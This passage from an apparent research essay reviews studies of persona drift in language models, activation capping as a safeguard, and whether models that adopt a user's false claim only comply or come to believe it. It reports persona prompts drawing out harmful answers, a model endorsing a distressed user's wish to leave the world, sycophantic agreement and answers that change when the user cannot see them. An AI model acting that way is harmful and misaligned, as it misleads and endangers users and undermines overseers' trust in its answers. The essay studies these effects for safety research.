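In *ContextEcho*, by contrast, long coding sessions changed the manner of many models. The two results may not conflict, because *ContextEcho* scored how readily a model stated preferences, and a model can state preferences without taking on another character. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, kept its default manner during coding in both.

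The users were simulated, although people checked whether the transcripts seemed natural. The three models are also well behind today's best, and none used a reasoning mode.

### Does the latest message set the position?

The researchers converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Using 15,000 messages for each model, they ran a regression to predict the position of the model's next reply from the message alone. The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply.

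The researchers conclude that a reply's position depends more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. If so, a model should return to the assistant end as soon as the user asks about something routine, such as a spreadsheet. The return would take longer if much of the position carried over from earlier turns.

But the regression can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each simulated user kept to one subject. Suppose emotional messages pull a model towards position 0 and coding messages pull it towards 10, and half of the distance from the new target carries over at each turn. After a few turns on one subject, the model settles near 0 or 10. The latest message then predicts the position very well, and there is little change left to predict. The same would be true if nothing carried over. The difference appears only when the subject changes:

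| Reply | Position if nothing carries over | Position if half the distance carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply about grief | 0 | 0 |
| First reply about coding | 10 | 5 |
| Second reply about coding | 10 | 7.5 |
| Third reply about coding | 10 | 8.75 |

The R² for the change is probably low partly because the subjects stayed steady. If consecutive messages had been unrelated and nothing had carried over, the latest message would have explained 27% to 39% of the change, half as much as it explained of the position, because the change would have depended equally on the message before. The lower figure of 10% suggests that consecutive messages tended to have similar effects.

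The simulated users also read the model's replies before writing their next message. A reply that had moved away from the assistant end could prompt a more emotional message, which would contain information about the model's earlier position. The researchers acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it.

The regression counts against one kind of carry-over, in which each emotional message moves the model a further step from its current position. If that happened, the message would predict the change in position well. To test for other kinds, a researcher could take conversations that switch subjects, add the previous reply's position to the regression, and see how much the predictions improve.

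### An insider trader who went back to being an assistant

In one case study, the user changed the kind of request. The user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position started far from the assistant end. It moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward the assistant end when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research.

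After enough of these explanations, Qwen's position had returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently given unethical information earlier, but when the user now asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. If Qwen would always refuse this request in a fresh conversation, about half of the broker's willingness to help had persisted even though the position looked normal.

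The gradual return suggests that some of the position carried over, since one ordinary question did not undo the role. However, the instruction to play the broker was still in the context, the questions differed in more than their subject, and this is only one conversation.

A larger experiment has a similar problem. The researchers gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The position of the first reply had a moderate correlation with how often the second was harmful (0.39 to 0.52). The role instruction was still in the context at the second turn, so it could have affected both replies.

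### Activation capping

To keep models near their default manner, the researchers set a minimum position, τ, and corrected any token's activations that fell below it:

new h = h + max(0, τ − h · v) × v

If the minimum is 5 and a token's position along the axis is 3, the correction adds 2. A token at 6 is left unchanged. The researchers call this activation capping, although it sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method, calls such a limit a floor.

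The researchers set τ at about the default assistant's average position and applied capping at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

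The researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits on these same tests and reported the best one, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new prompts. They also replayed several harmful conversations with capping. In one, Llama originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

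These results are further evidence that the position affects behaviour, but a capped model is not reverting by itself, because capping works more like a reminder at every token, without added text. The researchers did not test what happens if capping stops partway through a conversation.

### Persona carried in the model's earlier replies

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) provides more direct evidence of carry-over. It uses Qwen 3 32B and a conversation from *The Assistant Axis* in which the user gradually leads the model to claim that it is conscious.

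In one experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only while it was writing its replies. This kept the replies near the assistant end of the axis, but Qwen's positions while reading the user's messages were almost the same as without capping. The persona's position is therefore not an internal state that lasts from one reply to the next. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's messages.

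Beckmann and Butlin then looked at how the persona could survive that gap. A model takes the whole context into account at each turn, but the software usually stores the results of processing earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Attention heads draw on these stored results when the model writes. Beckmann and Butlin left the conversation's text unchanged but shifted the stored results for Qwen's own earlier replies towards the assistant end.

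When asked "who are you?" ten times, the original model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. On 12 other questions about experience, morality and safety, the original model averaged 5.5 and the edited one 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious persona).

The latest message was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The model was taking at least part of its persona from its earlier replies. This may be one way that earlier replies, which mattered so much as examples in the experiments by Robinette and colleagues, influence later ones.

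The experiment does not show how much of the persona would persist after a change of subject. A question about identity gives the model a strong reason to draw on what it said about itself, but a question about a spreadsheet might not. The latest message could therefore have a large effect on position because it determines how much of the earlier persona the model uses. Repeating the edit before a spreadsheet question would test this. If the edit did not change the reply, the persona had little influence on it, but the persona could still return when the user went back to the old subject.

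### A normal position with an altered answer

You can tell little about what a model claims from its position on the axis. A polite assistant that insists toads aren't frogs could still be at the assistant end. In *The Assistant Axis*, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Together, all the directions that distinguish the characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies.

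Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, measured something closer to a factual stance. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal representations that separates true from false answers to general yes-or-no questions. For each question, they calculated a margin by scoring both answers along this direction and subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's, so a positive margin means the true answer scored higher.

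The researchers then replayed scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the model's side makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by declaring itself a god. The average margin became negative for questions about chakras but stayed positive for general science. Gemma's accuracy showed the same pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the conversation about consciousness | After the conversation about chakras |
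|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

A researcher who changed the subject to science after the chakra conversation would see almost normal answers and might conclude that the model had recovered. But its answers about chakras would still be altered at that point. To find out whether a stance has reverted, researchers therefore have to return to the original subject in the final probe. Lampinen and colleagues did not put neutral turns before such a probe, so their results don't show whether the altered answers fade.

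The internal margin can change quickly in response to the conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, Gemma's margin switched back and forth with the side it was playing. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its own earlier answers. This moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, but it still did not favour the true answers.

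Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a direction can change meaning during a conversation. Pushing activations along a direction that normally made Gemma answer "yes" had the opposite effect on chakra questions after the chakra conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found a milder version of this, in which the internal direction for agreement shifted from turn to turn. The assistant axis comes from replies to single questions, so it may not measure quite the same thing at turn 15. Capping still worked in long conversations, which suggests that the axis keeps much of its meaning.

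A persona can also change what a model says with little effect on an internal measure of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. When a system prompt assigned the character, the model always gave that character's identity when asked, but its internal measure of truth changed little for false claims the character would have believed. Gemma's much larger change after the chakra conversation may have come from the scripted replies, in which the model repeatedly made such claims. But the two studies used different models and questions, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

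## What fast reversion shows about surface compliance

When a model drops a user's false answer soon after the user stops arguing, it is tempting to conclude that the model never really accepted it. The argument has three steps:

1. If a model only complied, its earlier answer should return once nobody is pressing it.
2. Its earlier answer does return.
3. Therefore it only complied.

A fast return to the earlier answer doesn't prove surface compliance, because something else could also have caused it. It is evidence of surface compliance only to the extent that it is more likely when a model has merely complied than when it has not.

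### Kelman's three kinds of influence

The idea behind the first step comes from social psychology. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, Kelman (1958) distinguished three ways people accept influence. In compliance, they go along to gain approval or a reward, or to avoid disapproval or punishment. In identification, they adopt a position because it is part of a relationship that matters to them, as when a new recruit picks up the opinions of an admired colleague. In internalisation, they accept the position because it fits their own values.

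Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, explains when three kinds of influence should show. Compliance shows only when the influencing person can observe the behaviour. Identification shows when the relationship is on the influenced person's mind, and internalisation shows whenever the values behind the position are relevant.

Kelman tested this on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to one of them. For another, the speaker could not see the answers but was still on the students' minds. For the remaining one, neither was true. The powerful speaker's influence depended on the speaker seeing the answers, the attractive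 speaker's on the students having the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's on neither.

Inferring surface compliance from a model's fast reversion works only if nothing else is likely to cause fast reversion. Kelman didn't need this assumption because he controlled the cause and observed its effect.

### Public and private answers

Researchers who study conformity have often made the same inference. They took agreement with a group as a response to social pressure if people agreed only in public, and as real acceptance if they also agreed in private. Wood (2000) concludes in *Attitude Change*, a review of the field, that a gap between public and private answers is "not reliably diagnostic" of people's motives.

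In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished conforming to meet other people's expectations from treating their answers as evidence. Students had to say which of three lines matched another line, after three other people had given the same wrong answer. Over 24 such trials, the students went along with the error 7.08 times on average when face to face and 5.92 times when they answered anonymously by pressing a button. Anonymity therefore reduced these errors by only about a sixth, although many students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

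Anonymous answers could also reflect social motives. When the researchers promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, anonymous students made 12.47 errors on average, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to their group.

Wood cites an analysis of 97 experiments of this type that found no more agreement in public than in private. *Group size and conformity* (Bond, 2005), an analysis of 125 such experiments, found that the size of the majority affected conformity differently when answers were private. Only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers, so this comparison rests on limited data.

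Compliance can also turn into belief. Wood describes an experiment in which researchers falsely accused people of a careless act while typing. Some participants had typed too fast to be sure of their innocence, and they confessed after a witness backed up the accusation. Over half later said in a separate discussion that they had done it, and over a third made up details. Persistence therefore doesn't show that someone sincerely accepted a claim from the start.

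### The user is still there

A useful test for surface compliance is whether the model answers differently when the argument is still in the context but the user won't see the answer. If "what the model would otherwise answer" instead meant its answer in a fresh context, every induced stance would count as surface compliance.

A model that tells users what they want to hear still has a reason to do so after the topic changes. If a user insists that toads aren't frogs and then spends ten turns planning a holiday, that user hasn't taken the claim back and will read the next answer. We would therefore expect the model to keep saying that toads aren't frogs.

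The first step of the argument therefore holds only for a narrower kind of compliance, in which the model gives way only while someone is pressing it. Reversion after a change of topic fits this kind, but it is evidence against continued flattery of the user. Neither kind requires the model to want approval, only that its answer depend on who is pressing or reading rather than on what the messages suggest about toads.

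### An example in log-odds

Compliance is easier to tell apart from belief when we work out what a believer would do. Suppose answer A is that toads are frogs and answer B is that they are different species. The log-odds of A compare the two:

log-odds of A = log(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

Zero means the answers are equally likely, and a positive number means A is more likely. Evidence is simple to handle on this scale because independent pieces add up.

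Suppose a reasoner starts at +2 and the user sends five messages in favour of B. The reasoner treats each message as evidence worth −0.8, in effect assuming that a user would be about 2.2 times as likely to send it if B were correct.

| Point in the conversation | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| After 1 message | +1.2 | 0.77 |
| After 2 messages | +0.4 | 0.60 |
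| After 3 messages | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| After 4 messages | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| After 5 messages | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| After ten turns about a holiday | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| After the user then retracts the claim | +2.0 | 0.88 |

The holiday turns contain no information about toads, so they give a reasoner who believed the user no reason to stop answering B. The retraction cancels the five messages, so we should expect a reasoner who had sincerely believed the user to return to A immediately.

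If a user retracts a claim, a model that had believed it would return to its earlier stance, but so would a model that had only complied, because the user no longer wants to hear agreement. Reversion after a retraction therefore can't distinguish belief from compliance. Reversion after only a change of topic is better evidence of compliance, since a model that had believed the user would have kept its new stance.

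A model that has come to believe its new stance should keep it when the topic changes, and doing so would be reasonable if the user deserved that much trust. But neither compliance nor sound reasoning explains why a model would keep the new stance after the user retracts what they said. A compliant model would follow the user back to its earlier stance, and a sound reasoner would discard evidence that its source had withdrawn.

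The example assumes that the user's word was the only evidence. If the user had also given an argument that the reasoner could check, that argument might still count after the retraction. Besides cancelling the earlier messages, a retraction can also be a reason to move above +2, because someone who argues hard for B and then gives it up has probably learned something.

### How closely real models follow this pattern

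Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide evidence that context can act on a model's answers in roughly this way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the model's side answered yes or no as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. They then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is:

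log-odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1−α)

b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The full version adds a term for changes the researchers made directly to the model's activations. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answers on held-out data.

When α is above zero, each new example adds less than the one before. A careful reasoner would also discount later messages from the same user, because they aren't independent evidence. If α were 0.5 in the toad example and the five messages still added up to −4, the first message would lower the log-odds from +2 to +0.2 and the second would lower them to −0.5, so the reasoner would change its answer after two messages instead of three. This resembles the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which 84% of the endorsements that models held at the end had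 first appeared after the first push.

The formula does not cover the two steps that matter most for reversion, because Bigelow and colleagues neither added neutral turns nor withdrew any examples. All of their examples pointed the same way. The examples also contained replies attributed to the model, while the toad messages contain a user's claims. The researchers assumed that the probability of an answer equals the model's belief in the persona behind it, but a model that complied more readily with each message could produce the same curve.

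### What the speed of a reversal measures

Even if every model's evidence faded at the same rate, some would return to their first answer much sooner than others. Suppose the five messages have a combined weight of −4 and lose 10% of their remaining weight with each neutral turn. The model treats them as evidence throughout, and only the starting point varies:

| Log-odds of A before the argument | Right after the argument | Neutral turns until A leads again |
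|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 3 |
| +2 | −2 | 7 |
| +1 | −3 | 14 |

The first of these models reverts sooner only because it started with a firmer answer. A researcher who tested the models after five neutral turns would find that only the first had reverted, and might wrongly conclude that its shift was only surface compliance. Researchers can compare reversion speeds only between questions with similar log-odds before and after the pressure.

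The written answer also hides gradual change. In all three rows the evidence fades smoothly, but a model that always writes its more probable answer switches from B to A in a single turn, so a sudden reversal doesn't mean the influence disappeared suddenly.

### When a retraction doesn't work

People often keep relying on evidence after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that a fire started near cans of paint in a storeroom, and then that the storeroom had been empty. Many still mention the paint when asked about the thick smoke, even if they remember the correction. Corrections tend to work better when they supply another cause for the fire.

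In Shnaidman's results, a retraction seldom fully restored the models' original answers, and trusted evidence worked much better. This looks similar to what happens in people, but the comparison is loose because a person has to remember the retraction, while a model rereads it just before answering.

When part of the shift survives a retraction, the false answer may have become more probable only because it appears in the text. In Shnaidman's experiment, texts that mentioned the wrong option without arguing for it left between 15% and 54% of the gap that the full argument did, depending on how they presented the option. When the user pushed the correct answer instead, the models gave it an average probability of 0.755 and the wrong option only 0.053, so the pushes did not simply confuse the models.

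### Other reasons for an answer to return or stay

Some reversions are responses to new pressure, because a reminder or a retraction also pushes the model in a particular direction. The small models that Dutta and colleagues tested nearly always accepted a correction, even an unsupported one. A model like that would seem to recover regardless of why it first changed its answer.

A model may also revert because it gives less weight to older text. Neutral turns put distance between the argument and the next question, so the argument could lose influence even if the model had treated it as evidence. Suppose three explanations are equally likely: the model gave way only while pressed, it took the claim as lasting evidence, or it gives less weight to older text. Suppose also that the chances of reversion after ten neutral turns are 80%, 10% and 80%, respectively. If the model then reverts, the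 probability that it took the claim as lasting evidence falls from 33% to 6%, but the other two explanations are tied at 47% each.

A result from Dutta and colleagues counts against the idea that models simply favor recent text. They tested the same set of pressing cues in 295 cases per arrangement, either spread over several turns or all in the last user message. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the cues were spread out, whereas a preference for recent text would predict the opposite. The differences for the other two models were not statistically significant. The test measured how models first adopt a false answer, and different factors could explain why they keep it.

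Their tests with neutral exchanges don't point to a single explanation either. Five neutral exchanges halved Llama 3.2 3B's false answers after mild pushes, but made almost no difference after a different set of pushes. It seems more likely that the wording affected how much influence remained than that the model complied with one set of messages and believed the other. The second explanation would follow if reversion showed compliance and persistence showed belief.

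Chance produces some reversions too. At log-odds of −2, answer A still has a probability of 0.12, so a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would return to A in about 12 of every 100 conversations even if the probabilities stayed the same. Researchers who follow only the conversations in which a model gave the false answer will count all of these as recoveries. Dutta and colleagues largely avoided this problem by always taking the most probable next word. In their follow-up, they sent each of 276 requests three times and got three identical replies to each.

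A model's tendency to agree with its own earlier words could explain why it returns to its first correct answer or why it keeps its later false one, because the conversation contains both. Early commitments can also strongly affect people's later answers. When students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment wrote down their own judgment before hearing the others, their errors in the face-to-face setting fell from 7.08 to 1.67, even though they knew nobody would collect the sheet.

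A model also puts its first answer on record before the pressure starts, but this seems to protect it less. All the models that Dutta and colleagues followed had given in despite answering correctly at first. Keeping only that first exchange helped Llama no more than replacing its correct answer with a neutral acknowledgment.

### Sincere changes that fade in people

Studies of persuasion in people help test the idea that a change of view that fades was never sincere. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues with an AI or a human persuader. They contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 rated their views again.

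Immediately after the conversation, the AI had moved this group's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. By the follow-up, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is a good reason to regard the remaining 1.9 points as sincere, but the other 11 points may have been sincere too, because people forget arguments, hear the other side and have new experiences. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Opinions that people sincerely held for a month could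 still have faded by the tenth month.

The 2026 study also measured real donations. After a conversation with an AI, participants gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had a neutral chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Some people may have donated partly to please the persuader, but the effect faded even though they had given up their own money.

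Models don't forget the way people do, because the whole argument is still in the context, and neutral turns don't introduce counterarguments. The human results therefore can't explain why a model returns to its earlier answer within a few turns. They show only that a sincere change of view can fade, so fading alone isn't evidence of surface compliance.

### A test that separates the explanations

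Kelman's questionnaires and the saved conversations used by Dutta and colleagues could be combined into a better test. A researcher would choose questions that a model answers correctly, have a user argue for a false answer until the model gives it, and save the conversation. Separate copies would then continue in five ways:

- The same user asks the question again at once, without pressing.
- The same user asks again after ten turns on an unrelated task.
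- The developer asks at once and tells the model that the user won't see the answer.
- The user retracts the claim without naming another answer, then asks again.
- The researcher replaces the model's own false replies with "Acknowledged", and the user asks again.

If A is the model's original answer and B is the user's, the explanations predict:

| Explanation | Asked again at once | After ten neutral turns | User won't see the answer | After a retraction | Own false replies replaced |
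|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way only while pressed | A | A | A | A | A |
| Tells this user what they want to hear | B | B | A | A | B |
| Treats the user's claim as evidence | B | B | B | A | B |
| Gives recent text more weight | B | A, gradually | B | A | B |
| Repeats its own earlier words | B | B | B | B | A |

The speed of reversion is informative only for distinguishing two reasons a model might give way. A model that gives way only while pressed should return to its earlier stance as soon as the user asks without pressing, while a model that favours recent text should return gradually as neutral turns accumulate. Testing after zero, two, five and ten neutral turns would show the difference, provided that the researcher compares questions with similar starting log-odds.

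Each continuation needs a control. To measure how much replies vary by chance, the researcher would run matched conversations without any pressure and sample each reply many times. The developer's message could itself hint that something is wrong, so half of the copies should say that the user will see the answer and half that the user won't. Only the difference in answers between these halves would count as an effect of the audience.

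The researcher could test whether a model treats any retraction as pressure to change its answer by having a different user argue for the correct answer, A, and then retract that claim. A reasoner who starts at +2 in favor of A would rise to +6 during the argument and return to +2 after the retraction, still answering A. A model that treats any retraction as pressure would switch to B.

If the model still gives B when the user can't see the answer, the researcher could add a task that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it, such as sorting animals for museum labels. This is like Kelman's last questionnaire, which students answered when the speaker wasn't watching and they weren't thinking about the speaker.

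Real models will probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the researcher should measure log-odds as well as written answers. Suppose the argument moves a model's log-odds from +2 to −2 when the user will see the answer, but only to −1 when the user won't. One of the four points then depends on the audience. If a retraction brings the log-odds back to +1, it has removed that point and two more that may have come from treating the argument as evidence. Neither compliance nor a sound use of evidence could explain the last point.
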